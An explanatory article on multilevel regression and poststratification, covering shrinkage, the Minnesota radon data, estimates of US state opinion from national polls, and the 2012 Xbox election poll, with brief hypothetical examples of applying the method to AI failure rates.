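# Multilevel regression and poststratification for estimating failure rates in sparse cells

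## How the method works and what it assumes

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a statistical method for estimating a rate in many small groups and combining those estimates into a rate for the whole population. The analyst fits a regression model that predicts the rate in every group, then averages the predictions, weighting each by its group's share of the population. *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) introduced the combination for opinion surveys. MRP is now political scientists' usual way of estimating opinion in states and constituencies from a national poll, and public-health researchers use it to map disease by county. The same arithmetic applies to the failure rate of an AI system, meaning the share of interactions in which the system does the harmful or wrong thing the evaluator is counting.

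Statisticians divide a population into cells, each defined by one combination of attributes, such as Ohio women in their thirties with a degree, or minors asking for medical advice in Swahili. The target population is the one the estimate has to describe, such as an electorate or all the conversations people have with a deployed model.

An analyst who splits a sample into cells faces two problems. The sample's mix of cells rarely matches the target population's, because some people answer polls more readily than others and evaluators test some uses of a system more than others. The number of observations per cell also falls quickly, because each new attribute multiplies the number of cells. *Introduction to MRP*, by Lopez-Martin, Phillips and Gelman, divides American adults by state, age, gender, ethnicity and education, which gives 50 × 6 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 12,000 cells for a sample of 5,000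 respondents. At least 7,000 of those cells are empty, and most of the rest are sparse cells, with too few observations for their own averages to be reliable.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, an analysis of a poll on the Xbox gaming platform, that an analyst can reasonably treat the sampled members of a cell as a random draw from that cell only if the cells are fine. Fine cells are sparse, but merging them until each has enough data would weaken this assumption. MRP keeps the fine cells, uses regression to handle the sparseness, and uses poststratification to correct the mix of cells.

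### Reweighting the cells

Poststratification weights each cell's estimate by the size of that cell in the target population. If $N_j$ is the number of people (or conversations) in cell $j$ and $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated rate there, the estimate for the population is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

The same formula gives the rate in any part of the population, such as one state or one language, if the sums run only over the cells in that part.

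In a hypothetical example, reviewers read 1,000 conversations with an AI system and mark the failures. Most of the conversations come from programmers, because they were the first to agree to share theirs.

| Type of request | Conversations reviewed | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 800 | 8 | 1% | 30% |
| General questions | 150 | 6 | 4% | 50% |
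| Medical advice | 50 | 5 | 10% | 20% |

The raw average is 19 failures in 1,000, or 1.9%. Reweighting by actual use gives 0.30 × 1% + 0.50 × 4% + 0.20 × 10% = 4.3%, more than twice as much. The two figures differ because coding makes up 80% of the conversations reviewers read but only 30% of actual use.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. It raises the standard error from about 0.4 percentage points to about 1.2, because 70% of the weight falls on the 200 conversations in the two smaller cells. With three cells, removing the bias is worth that loss of precision. But with thousands of cells, many holding one conversation or none, the cells' own data can't provide a usable $\hat\theta_j$ for every term in the sum, so the missing estimates have to draw on other data.

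### Three ways to fill in a cell

One option, called no pooling, is to use each cell's own average, or direct estimate. Complete pooling instead gives every cell the average of the whole sample. Partial pooling estimates all cells together, so each estimate is a compromise between the cell's own data and data from the other cells.

Gelman and Hill (2006), in *Multilevel linear models*, compare no pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling using measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer, in 919 houses across Minnesota's 85 counties. Without pooling, the county with the highest average is Lac Qui Parle, where the survey measured only two houses. It may well be a high-radon county, but two readings are weak evidence that it is the highest of the 85. Averages from small samples vary widely, so a ranking of direct estimates tends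 to put counties with few measurements at both ends, whatever their true levels. Complete pooling removes this variation, but it also removes the real differences between counties, which the survey needed in order to find the counties with dangerous houses.

Partial pooling needs a rule for how far to trust each county. Write $\bar y_j$ for the average of the $n_j$ observations in cell $j$, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of single observations within a cell. The average then misses the true value $\theta_j$ with a sampling variance of $\sigma^2/n_j$. Suppose also that the true values scatter around a common mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. Take a mixture of the two sources as the estimate:

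$$\hat\theta_j = w_j\,\bar y_j + (1-w_j)\,\mu.$$

Its expected squared error has two parts: $w_j^2\,\sigma^2/n_j$ from sampling noise, and $(1-w_j)^2\,\tau^2$ from treating the cell as more typical than it is. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_j$ to zero gives the weight that makes the total smallest:

$$w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}.$$

The weight on a cell's own observed rate is the between-cell variance divided by the sum of the between-cell variance and the sampling variance. If the between-cell variation and the sampling error are both normally distributed, Bayes' theorem gives the same formula. The pull towards $\mu$ is called shrinkage, and it grows as $n_j$ falls.

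In the radon data, Gelman and Hill estimate a standard deviation of 0.33 between counties and 0.76 within them, on a logarithmic scale and after allowing for whether a reading came from the basement or the first floor. Anoka County has 52 measurements, according to notes for a University of Toronto lecture that reuses the data. The variance between counties is 0.33² = 0.109 and Anoka's sampling variance is 0.76²/52 = 0.011, so the county's own average gets a weight of 0.109/(0.109 + 0.011) = 0.91. Lac Qui Parle, with two measurements, has a sampling variance of 0.289 and a weight of 0.27, so nearly three quarters of its estimate comes from the other counties. A county's own data and the general pattern count equally when the county has about five measurements.

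The two readings from Lac Qui Parle, adjusted to basement level, put the county at roughly 4.4 times the typical Minnesota level. Partial pooling shrinks that estimate to about 1.5 times. This corrects a false alarm if the two houses were flukes, but makes the county look fairly ordinary if its level really is that high. Two readings cannot separate these cases, so the amount of shrinkage depends on how much counties usually differ. A true level of 4.4 times the average would lie more than four standard deviations out, which is almost impossible under a normal distribution.

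Partial pooling predicts more accurately on average. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, removed single radon measurements from the Minnesota data and predicted each one from the rest. The typical error was 0.84 with complete pooling, 0.86 with no pooling and 0.79 with partial pooling. The gain was bigger when Gelman removed whole counties and predicted their averages, with an error of 0.40 for the multilevel model and 0.50 for complete pooling. A removed county contributes no radon measurements, so this second gain must come from the model's other input, a measurement of uranium in each county's soil.

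A fact of that kind about a whole cell or group of cells is a cell-level predictor. Including one in the model makes sparse cells shrink towards the value that the regression predicts for cells like them, instead of towards the overall mean. Si (2020) shows in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* that this also matters for the population total. When the model has no predictors, the MRP estimate is approximately a blend of the poststratified average and the raw average, and it lies closer to the raw average when the cells are sparser. This happens because reweighting can only correct for differences between cells that the model has preserved. In the invented example above, if the two smaller cells had shrunk all the way to the sample mean of 1.9%, the reweighted total would have been 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 1.9% = 1.6%, which is further from 4.3% than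 the uncorrected figure.

### The regression model

With several attributes, the analyst does not pool all cells towards one number. A regression breaks each cell's rate into contributions from its attributes and pools those. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is a multilevel logistic regression. The version below is a trimmed form of the one in *Introduction to MRP*, where the question was whether employers should be able to decline to cover abortions in insurance plans:

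$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\beta_0 + a^{\text{eth}}_{r[i]} + a^{\text{educ}}_{e[i]} + a^{\text{educ.eth}}_{e[i],r[i]} + a^{\text{state}}_{s[i]}\right)$$

$$a^{\text{eth}}_r \sim N(0,\sigma^2_{\text{eth}}),\quad a^{\text{educ}}_e \sim N(0,\sigma^2_{\text{educ}}),\quad a^{\text{educ.eth}}_{e,r} \sim N(0,\sigma^2_{\text{educ.eth}}),\quad a^{\text{state}}_s \sim N(\gamma\,\text{RepVote}_s,\ \sigma^2_{\text{state}})$$

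The left side is the probability that respondent $i$ agrees. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ converts any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and −3 becomes about 5%. The intercept $\beta_0$ sets the general level, and the terms $a^{\text{eth}}$ and $a^{\text{educ}}$ shift it up or down for the respondent's ethnicity $r$ and education $e$. The interaction term $a^{\text{educ.eth}}$ allows a particular combination of ethnicity and education to differ from the sum of their separate effects. The state term includes a cell-level predictor, $\text{RepVote}_s$, which is the state's Republican vote share in 2016. The estimate for a state with few respondents therefore moves towards the level of states with similar vote shares.

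A model of this kind has far fewer unknowns than cells. The *Poststratification* chapter of the guide to Stan, a programming language for fitting such models, gives the example of a division by age, sex, income and state, which has 4 × 2 × 5 × 50 = 2,000 cells but only 4 + 2 + 5 + 50 = 61 coefficients. Every respondent in Ohio helps to estimate the Ohio term, whatever that person's age or income. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, and it allows the model to produce estimates even for cells, or entire states, that the survey missed.

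The second line of the model pools the groups' coefficients. An ordinary regression would estimate each coefficient separately, which works badly for small groups. Lopez-Martin, Phillips and Gelman imagine a survey that reached ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom agreed with the statement. The ordinary estimate of that group's coefficient is minus infinity, which implies that no Hispanic person anywhere agrees. The multilevel model assumes that the ethnicity coefficients come from a common bell curve centred on zero, which pulls the estimate toward zero and leaves it negative but finite.

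How far each group's estimate is pulled back depends on the width of the curve, $\sigma_{\text{eth}}$, which the analyst estimates from the data along with everything else. If the groups' observed rates differ by much more than chance would produce, the estimated width is large and pooling is weak. If they differ by no more than chance, the width is near zero and the groups' estimates are pulled towards a single value. In the fitted model, which also included age, gender and region, the width was 0.374 for ethnicity, 0.203 for states (after allowing for vote share and region) and 0.084 for combinations of education and ethnicity. Dividing these widths by four gives rough differences in probability near the middle of the scale, so ethnic groups typically varied by about 9 percentage points and the combinations by about 2. Estimating a width takes a fair number of groups, so the model treats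 gender, which has two categories in these data, as an ordinary coefficient.

The small width for combinations can make it hard to find a dangerous cell, one whose true rate lies far above that of the cells the model treats as similar. Suppose one combination of education and ethnicity differed by 1.0 on the logit scale, enough to move a rate from 50% to 73%. With a width of 0.084, that is a deviation of twelve standard deviations, and the combination would need around 570 respondents before its own data counted for half of its estimate. A deviation that large would widen the estimated curve and so weaken the shrinkage somewhat, but one exception among twenty combinations has a limited effect on the width. If the analyst leaves the interaction out, the model cannot represent the exception at all.

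Fitting the model by Bayesian methods yields many sets of plausible cell values, usually a thousand or more. The analyst poststratifies each set separately and reads the uncertainty from the spread of the results. *Introduction to MRP* fits the model to a sample of 5,000 people from a survey of nearly 60,000, then checks the estimates against the full survey. Nationally, MRP gave 43.3%, the raw sample 43.1% and the full survey 43.4%. The sample was already representative, so MRP had almost nothing to correct. The benefit appeared at the state level, where the MRP estimates were closer to the full survey than the direct estimates were, especially in states with few respondents.

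### What the method assumes

Poststratification corrects the sample's mix of cells and nothing else, so the sampled members of a cell have to stand in fairly for those the sample missed. Si shows that either of two conditions is enough: every member of a cell has the same chance of entering the sample, or those who enter have the same average outcome as those who do not. If both fail, the poststratified estimate carries a bias of

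$$\sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,(1-\psi_j)\,(\bar Y_{jR}-\bar Y_{jM}),$$

where $\psi_j$ is the share of cell $j$ that responds, $\bar Y_{jR}$ is the average outcome among those who respond and $\bar Y_{jM}$ the average among those who do not. Suppose a tenth of a cell's users send in reports, with a true failure rate of 2% in their conversations and 5% in everyone else's. The estimate for that cell will then be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points too low, and more reports from the same sort of user will hardly change it. Chris Hanretty, a political scientist, gives the standard polling case in *An introduction to multilevel regression and post-stratification for estimating constituency opinion*. Members of online panels care more about politics than their neighbours of the same age and education. If interest in politics goes with the opinion under study, MRP will overestimate that opinion everywhere. This is selection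 within cells, and the only remedy inside the method is to add the missing attribute to the cells.

The method assumes that the analyst knows how large each cell is, which is harder to satisfy as attributes are added. A census office may publish age by gender and gender by education for a district but withhold the full three-way table for privacy, and few censuses ask about party loyalty. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, reviews how researchers estimate the missing cell sizes. Some multiply the separate totals together as if the attributes were independent. Others adjust a national survey's table until it matches the local totals. Marbach notes that political scientists in practice ignore the uncertainty this adds, which makes their intervals too short. Marbach proposes computing the lowest and highest estimates that any table consistent with the published totals could produce. For a set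 of Swiss referendums, these bounds were narrow enough to separate high-support from low-support areas.

The bounds widen when the failure rate for a combination of attributes differs from what their separate effects add up to. Suppose 20% of conversations involve minors, 10% involve medical advice, and the failure rate is 1% with neither trait, 3% with one and 20% with both. If the traits are independent, 2% of conversations have both and the overall failure rate is 1.9%. But the two totals alone allow any overlap from 0% to 10%, which puts the overall rate between 1.6% and 3.1%. If the rate with both traits were instead 5%, which is the 1% baseline plus 2 percentage points for each trait, the size of the overlap would not affect the overall rate. Errors in cell sizes therefore do the most harm when some combination has an unusually high failure rate.

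The method also assumes that cells resemble one another in the way the model describes. After accounting for the predictors, each group's remaining difference should behave like a random draw from a common distribution. This assumption can fail. In the radon data, Gelman and Hill notice that Minnesota counties with more measurements tend to have lower radon. Sparse counties therefore tend to have higher levels, and a model that shrinks their estimates towards the state average systematically understates radon in the counties that ought to cause concern. A predictor that accounts for the pattern, as soil uranium might, would correct this bias.

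Weak predictors cause a related failure. Si re-examined a published study in which MRP had performed worse than other methods, and found that the attributes in the model had little connection with the outcome. The model had underestimated the variation between cells and shrunk their estimates too far towards the mean. Hanretty adds that MRP can fail when the answers don't all come from the same process. A question about "your local MP" concerns a different politician in each constituency. Being a Conservative voter therefore raises approval in some seats and lowers it in others, so a model with one coefficient for Conservative voters will be wrong in some of them. Hanretty also reports trouble with opinions that fewer than 1 or 2% of people hold, and many failure rates of AI systems are that low.

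The estimate for an empty cell depends entirely on this assumption. In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) add a separate condition that every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the survey. They note that this is hard to defend for convenience samples. The software will return an estimate for the empty cell whether or not these conditions hold.

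### Weighting individual responses instead

The older way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to take a weighted average of the responses. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) describes the common techniques, including raking, which repeatedly adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches the population on each attribute separately. The weights depend on who responded, not on their answers, so one set works for every question in a survey, whereas MRP needs a new model for each outcome. The drawback is that a few people from an under-represented group can end up with very large weights. Giordano and colleagues ran both methods on a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46% of whom had kept their surname. MRP estimated that 29% of all American women married to men had kept theirs, and raking estimated 26%. Some raking weights exceeded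 30, and the raking estimate had a standard error about 30% larger than MRP's. But raking matched the population's combinations of education and decade of marriage and MRP did not, although neither method had targeted them. In the slides *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020), Si shows that MRP acts approximately as if it gave each response its ordinary poststratification weight, shrunk towards 1 by the same factor $w_j$ that shrinks the cell estimates. The methods differ when a cell is empty, because MRP can still use the model's prediction there but weighting has no response to weight.

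## Estimating opinion in US states from national polls

American states set their own policy on many issues, and political scientists want to know how closely it follows what residents want. National polls are plentiful, but a typical one reaches only about 1,500 people. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, calculate how many of them would live in each state and the District of Columbia. Only California and Texas would have more than 100 respondents, 25 states would have fewer than 20, and the smallest would have about three. A direct estimate from 20 respondents has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference between most pairs of states on most questions.

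Until the end of the twentieth century, researchers mostly estimated state opinion by merging national surveys and averaging the responses in each state, a procedure called disaggregation (Caughey and Warshaw 2019). It works only if pollsters have asked the same question many times. One study of attitudes to gender roles (cited in Buttice and Highton) merged 22 years of the General Social Survey and still had usable estimates for only 38 states. It also had to treat those 22 years as one point in time, although attitudes changed a great deal over that period.

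### Checks against election results

In 1997, Gelman and Little combined multilevel regression with poststratification, which let them use far more cells and therefore far more census information about each state. *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* applied the method to US pre-election polls and compared the state estimates with the election results on graphs.

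Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, repeated the exercise with polls from 1988 and 1992. Hanretty's *An introduction to multilevel regression and post-stratification for estimating constituency opinion* lists the voter attributes they used: sex, ethnicity (African-American or other), four age groups and four levels of education. These give 64 types of voter per state and 3,200 cells across the fifty states. The 1990 census provided the number of people in each cell, such as the 66,177 men in Alabama who were not African-American, were aged 18 to 29 and had no high school diploma. The model also included each state's previous presidential vote. Its estimates were closer to the state results than those from the models political scientists commonly used at the time.

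Elections are a rare case in which the true answer is known for every state. They are also a favourable case for MRP, since few things predict a state's presidential vote as well as its previous one. The same caution applies to later successes. *Predicting 2016 State Election Results with a National Tracking Poll and MRP* (Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer, 2017) used 9,485 interviews and got the winner right everywhere except Michigan. But its model included past party vote shares, most states were never in doubt, and the paper appeared five months after the vote. Park and colleagues expected the method to be used mainly to estimate opinion on issues, where there is no official count and no previous result to put in the model.

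### Small samples checked against large ones

Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in the States?*, tested the method without election results. They treated the raw state averages from a large pool of survey responses as the true values, then measured how closely MRP and disaggregation could recover them from smaller samples. They did this for presidential vote and opinion on same-sex marriage. For same-sex marriage, according to Hanretty, they merged four national surveys with a total of 6,458 respondents, or about 130 per state.

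Disaggregation and MRP performed about equally well with large samples. As the samples shrank, disaggregation's errors grew steeply while MRP's hardly changed. Lax and Phillips concluded that a single national poll of about 1,400 people could give respectable estimates for every state. Warshaw and Rodden (2010) extended MRP to congressional districts, and their published study covered six issues. Buttice and Highton list the study's small-sample correlations with the benchmark, which ranged from 0.51 to 0.81.

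If the conclusion held generally, thousands of archived polls could be used to estimate state opinion. Researchers were already relying on it. Kastellec, Lax and Phillips estimated state opinion on ten Supreme Court nominees from surveys with a median of 2,858 respondents, and Lax and Phillips did the same for 39 state policies. But the evidence that small samples were enough came from at most eight questions, two of them about same-sex marriage.

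### Eighty-nine questions

Buttice and Highton assembled 89 policy questions, each put to at least 25,000 people in academic surveys. For each question, they treated all the respondents as the population, drew 200 random samples of 1,500, and ran MRP on each sample. They used the same model throughout, with age, education, gender and ethnicity as individual-level predictors. Its two state-level predictors were the Republican share of the presidential vote and the share of residents who were evangelical Protestants or Mormons.

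Across the 89 questions, the average correlation between the estimates and the true state values ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, with a median of 0.56. It was below 0.50 on 33 questions. It averaged 0.81 on the 13 questions about abortion, gay rights or stem cell research, which were like those that had done well in the earlier studies, and 0.51 on the other 76.

Disaggregation, which uses raw state averages, did worse still. Its average correlation was 0.36, and its typical error was 1.97 times the standard deviation of true opinion across states, compared with 0.71 for MRP.

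MRP did have more bias than disaggregation, where bias is the error that remains after averaging over many repeated polls. Its bias averaged 0.52 standard deviations, against 0.14 for disaggregation, and was larger on all 89 questions. Shrinkage causes this difference. Buttice and Highton consider it a minor drawback, since a researcher normally has one poll and cares about its total error. That is reasonable for average accuracy. But if a state's residents think differently from what its predictors suggest, MRP will pull the estimate in the same direction in every poll, so agreement among several polls is weak evidence that the state fits its predictors.

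### What makes the estimates good or bad

Differences in accuracy between questions depended mostly on how well the state-level predictors tracked true opinion across states and on how much opinion differed between states. The second factor was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation in opinion that lies between states. The strength of the individual-level predictors, such as age and education, made little difference.

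On the 13 cultural questions, the two state-level predictors explained an average of 63% of the variation between states, compared with 31% on the others. The intraclass correlation was 0.024 on the cultural questions and 0.009 on the others. For a question that splits the country evenly, those values mean that the standard deviation between states is about 8 and 5 percentage points, respectively. The share of evangelicals in a state is a good predictor of its views on abortion but a much weaker predictor of its views on trade agreements.

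The two conditions tend to occur together, so Buttice and Highton separated them by simulation. In their artificial populations, strong predictors accounted for 82% of the variation between states and weak ones for 5%, and the intraclass correlation was either 0.04 or 0.002. The last column below converts the estimation errors into approximate percentage points.

| State-level predictors | Differences between states | Correlation with true values | Average error, in standard deviations of true opinion | Average error, in points |
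| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Small | 0.17 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 | 0.62 | 6 |
| Strong | Small | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 | 0.42 | 4 |

The estimates in the first row are off by only 2 points, but they are nearly useless for telling states apart because the states differ by about that much. The errors in the last row are twice as large, yet the estimates put the states in roughly the right order. A small average error can therefore result simply from most groups being alike.

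The confidence intervals also did not reliably indicate how far off the estimates could be. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 79% to 91% of the time, depending on the condition. The rate varied more among individual states. Even with strong predictors and large differences, where the estimates were best, 42% of states had intervals that contained the true value less than 85% of the time.

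A rough calculation shows why the predictor matters so much. Suppose states differ on a question with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and one state has 20 respondents. Without a state-level predictor, the model gives the state's own data only 15% of the weight, and the expected error is 4.3 points, barely better than assigning the state the national average. With a predictor that accounts for 80% of the differences between states, the expected error falls to about 2.1 points. Without the predictor, the pollster would need about 470 respondents in that state to reach the same accuracy.

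Researchers can't tell from one poll whether they have such a predictor. In the same example, sampling error makes up 85% of the variation in the averages of states that size, so even a perfect predictor would account for only 15% of the observed variation. Buttice and Highton looked for a way to infer a predictor's real strength from a single sample and found none reliable enough. They ask researchers to argue from knowledge of the subject that the predictor should track the opinion in question. Hanretty gives an example unlikely to be on a standard list of predictors: the share of residents without a passport strongly predicted which British local authorities voted to leave the European Union.

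Doubling the sample to 3,000 respondents barely improved the estimates. With 10,000 respondents, the average correlation rose to 0.75, and the biggest gains came on the questions where MRP had done worst.

The uneven accuracy also makes questions harder to compare. Lax and Phillips reported that some state policies follow public opinion more closely than others. Buttice and Highton point out that this pattern would appear even if every policy followed opinion equally, because the estimates of opinion are noisier for some policies.

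### The replies

Within weeks, Gelman (2013) published responses in *Mister P* from Lax and Phillips and from Yair Ghitza, a political scientist who had worked with Gelman on MRP. Lax and Phillips agreed that a good state-level predictor is essential and said they had recommended using one in 2009. They thought the 89 questions showed what happens when someone picks a survey question at random and applies whatever predictor is available. Published studies had mostly chosen questions that suit the method, and only one had omitted a state-level predictor.

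Lax and Phillips objected mainly that the benchmark was itself noisy. Even a survey of 30,000 people has few respondents in small states (Buttice and Highton mention one with 95 Vermonters), so the "true" values contain sampling error, which lowers the correlation however good the MRP estimates are. For a 2010 survey from one of the series that Buttice and Highton used, Lax and Phillips put the average reliability of such a benchmark at about 0.8, with a range across questions from 0.3 to 0.9. They guessed that the real correlations were about a third higher than reported. That seems generous, because the usual correction divides by the square root of the reliability. A reliability of 0.8 would raise the correlations by about 12%, and raising them by a third would require a reliability as low as about 0.56.

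Ghitza reran the analysis with two changes. He took the cell sizes from the census, where Buttice and Highton had used the survey itself, and he treated MRP estimates from the full survey as the true values. The correlations rose by about 40% on average. The first change is clearly an improvement. The second is harder to accept, because in a state like Vermont the full-survey estimate still depends heavily on the model. Two estimates that use the same predictors will tend to agree, even where the predictors are wrong. Ghitza argues that the model has a separate term for each state, so at worst the procedure amounts to weighting the responses. That holds for states with plenty of respondents, but Vermont has few, so its estimate would still be pulled toward the value the predictors imply.

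Neither reply applies to the simulations, in which Buttice and Highton knew the true values exactly and the average correlation still ranged from 0.17 to 0.87. So the survey results probably understate how well MRP does on a typical question, but the wide variation between questions is real. Lax and Phillips's own forecast for a small poll was fairly modest: a median error of about 2.7 points across states, a correlation of at least about 0.6, and a spread between the estimates roughly 0.78 times the real one. The last two figures imply that a state 10 points above the national average would be estimated, on average, at about 5 points above it (10 × 0.6 × 0.78), or about 6 points if the true correlation is 0.8.

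### Groups that differ from the sum of their attributes

Lax and Phillips also advised that interactions between individual attributes are unnecessary. Ghitza added that this applies to state totals, and that interactions can matter much more for subgroups within states. Without interactions, a model cannot represent a group whose opinion differs from the sum of the effects of its attributes.

Suppose a fifth of voters are under 30, a fifth live in rural areas, and the two traits are independent. A policy has 40% support in every group except young rural voters, 70% of whom favour it. The table shows what an additive logistic regression would estimate with unlimited data.

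| Group | Share of voters | True support | Additive estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither young nor rural | 64% | 40% | 39% |
| Young, not rural | 16% | 40% | 45% |
| Rural, not young | 16% | 40% | 45% |
| Young and rural | 4% | 70% | 51% |

The model gets the total right, at 41.2%, and gets the averages for young voters and for rural voters exactly right. But its estimate for the unusual group is much too low, and it spreads part of that group's excess over other young voters and other rural voters, who are not unusual. Someone checking only totals would miss these errors, and a larger sample would not remove them.

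An interaction term for young rural voters fixes this but takes more data to estimate. If two yes-or-no traits split a sample of $n$ people into equal quarters, the effect of one trait is the difference between the averages of two halves, with variance $4\sigma^2/n$. The interaction is a difference between two differences of quarters, with variance $16\sigma^2/n$, so estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many respondents. Including every pairwise interaction in the Stan guide's division by age, sex, income and state would also add 588 coefficients to the original 61. A poll of 1,500 would have an average of six people for each of the 250 coefficients for income within state.

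In a 2007 review of survey weighting, Gelman warned that ordinary regression adjustments can become highly variable when they include many interactions, and gave this as a reason to use multilevel models. Partial pooling reduces this variability, but it may shrink real exceptions as well as spurious ones.

In *Deep Interactions with MRP*, Ghitza and Gelman (2013) built a model of this kind for turnout and vote choice, using five factors and many of their combinations to produce estimates for groups as specific as African-American women in Kansas. An entry in an online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Deep Interactions with MRP*, describes a 2017 attempt by Lei and colleagues to repeat the work. The results were mixed, with the same general pattern of income and voting but differences in particular states. These differences are unsurprising because there is so little data behind each state's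 interaction terms, and they suggest that the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any one state's version of it.

In *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, Goplerud (2023) used the same 89 questions to measure how much data such models need. Goplerud combined an interaction model with several machine-learning methods and set their weights by cross-validation, which scores each method on responses held out from fitting. The interaction model received the largest weight once samples exceeded 1,500, and more than 40% of the total at 5,000 and above. When the comparison also included simpler MRP models, the additive ones lost weight as the samples grew.

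Goplerud also corrected an earlier finding that BART, a flexible tree-based method that finds interactions automatically, cut MRP's errors by 20 to 30%. The code behind that finding had mistakenly added random noise to the MRP estimates. Without the noise, BART was only slightly better than even the additive model at 1,500 respondents. These comparisons score state averages, where an additive model's errors largely cancel, so they are weak evidence of how well any of the methods would find the young rural voters.

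Estimates for subgroups usually can't be checked against election results, because the ballot is secret and states publish votes by place, not by age or ethnicity. Ghitza and Gelman (2020), in *Voter Registration Databases and MRP*, later extended the approach to twelve factors, including party registration and past turnout. They matched 17,424 poll respondents to voter records and projected the respondents' 2012 preferences onto 191 million registered voters. The results resembled exit polls for the nation and the states. For smaller groups, Ghitza and Gelman could say only that the estimates looked stable and plausible, but shrinking estimates towards those of neighbouring groups usually makes them look that way even when they are inaccurate.

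## The 2012 Xbox poll

In the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, Wang and colleagues ran a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform. It collected hundreds of thousands of responses, nearly all from men. The sample was large but unrepresentative, unlike the polls used to estimate state opinion, which were roughly representative but too small. Statisticians mostly know MRP as a way to reduce random error, as Gelman, Goel and colleagues point out in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, but Wang and colleagues needed it to remove a large bias.

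The standard warning against such polls dates from 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots to ten million Americans. The final count, reproduced by the teaching site History Matters, was 1,293,669 for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine predicted that Landon would win with 57% of the vote, but Roosevelt carried every state except Maine and Vermont. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, report that the mailing list came from telephone directories and car registrations, and that 24% of the people on it replied. The usual explanation for the error is that people with telephones and cars were richer and more Republican than other voters, although Lusinchi, in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, questions whether telephone and car owners were to blame.

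Pollsters concluded that a small representative sample is better than a huge skewed one, but by 2012 representative samples had become hard to get. Response rates for random telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, according to Wang and colleagues, so the people who answered those polls had largely selected themselves too.

### The sample and the cells

Xbox users could answer the poll once a day, but they received no invitation and had to find it on the platform's home page each time. On their first visit they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 presidential vote. The poll produced 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people, more than 30,000 of whom took part at least five times.

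Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw responses pointed to a Romney landslide, much as the *Digest*'s had pointed to Landon, but Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

The eight attributes divide voters into 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 51 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 176,256 cells (the 51 are the states and the District of Columbia). Wang and colleagues fitted a new model for each day, using the interviews from that day and the three before it. Each model had about 67,000 interviews on average, so more than 60% of the cells were usually empty.

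A respondent could support Obama, Romney or neither, but a logistic regression handles only two outcomes. The researchers therefore split the question in two. The first model estimates the probability $p_j$ that a person in cell $j$ supports either of the two main candidates. The second uses only the people who do, and estimates the probability $q_j$ that such a person supports Obama. If $p_j$ is 90% and $q_j$ is 60%, then 54% of the cell supports Obama and 36% supports Romney. Obama's share of the two-party vote in any group of cells is

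$$\frac{\sum_j N_j\,p_j\,q_j}{\sum_j N_j\,p_j},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of voters in the cell. Both models have the form described earlier, with Obama's 2008 vote share in each state as the cell-level predictor. Each has 74 partially pooled coefficients and no interactions.

The cell sizes were harder to find because the usual government survey does not ask about party. Wang and colleagues instead used the 2008 exit polls, in which interviewers questioned 101,638 people as they left polling stations. There were more cells than respondents, so at least 74,000 cells had no one in them. The resulting errors in cell size largely cancel in a total for the country or a big state, but they matter more for small groups. The researchers chose the 2008 exit polls over those of 2012 because a forecaster could have used the 2008 data during the campaign. However, they did the analysis after the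 election, as Goel (2013) acknowledges in *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, so they already knew the result when they chose their model.

### How close the estimates came

The table gives the errors for the day before the election. Official results exist for the country and the states, but the only benchmark for groups of voters was the 2012 national exit poll.

| Estimate | Benchmark | Error in percentage points |
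| --- | --- | --- |
| National vote | Official result | 0.6 |
| 50 states and the District of Columbia | Official results | Mean 2.5, median 1.8 |
| Groups with one shared attribute, such as women | Exit poll | Median 1.5 |
| 149 groups with two shared attributes, such as Hispanics under 30 | Exit poll | Median 2.4 |
| The 30 largest of those 149 groups | Exit poll | Median 1.9, mean 2.2 |

In the last days of the campaign, the national estimate was closer to the result than Pollster.com's average of conventional polls.

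Obama's support among women aged 65 and over was obviously hard to estimate from a poll of Xbox users. MRP put it at 49.5%, and the exit poll put it at 48.5%. The model had no interactions, so it estimated the coefficient for women from women of all ages and the coefficient for people aged 65 and over from both sexes. It therefore did not need many older women in the sample. The 2008 exit poll supplied the number of Democrats, Republicans and past Obama voters among older women. The estimate would have been wrong if older women's support for Obama had differed from what all these attributes together implied.

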